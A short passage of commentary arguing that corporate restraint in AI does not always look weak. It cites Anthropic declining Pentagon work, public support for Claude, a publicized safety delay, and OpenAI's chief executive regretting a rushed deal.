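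Dasdan's claim that restraint looks weak also holds only for some audiences. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal as disloyalty, but customers downloaded Claude in large numbers because of it. Anthropic also chose to publicize the delay to its next training run, and described it as holding itself "to a higher standard of safety." Its executives evidently expected the public to admire caution. OpenAI took the work Anthropic had turned down, and within days its chief executive said he should not have rushed.
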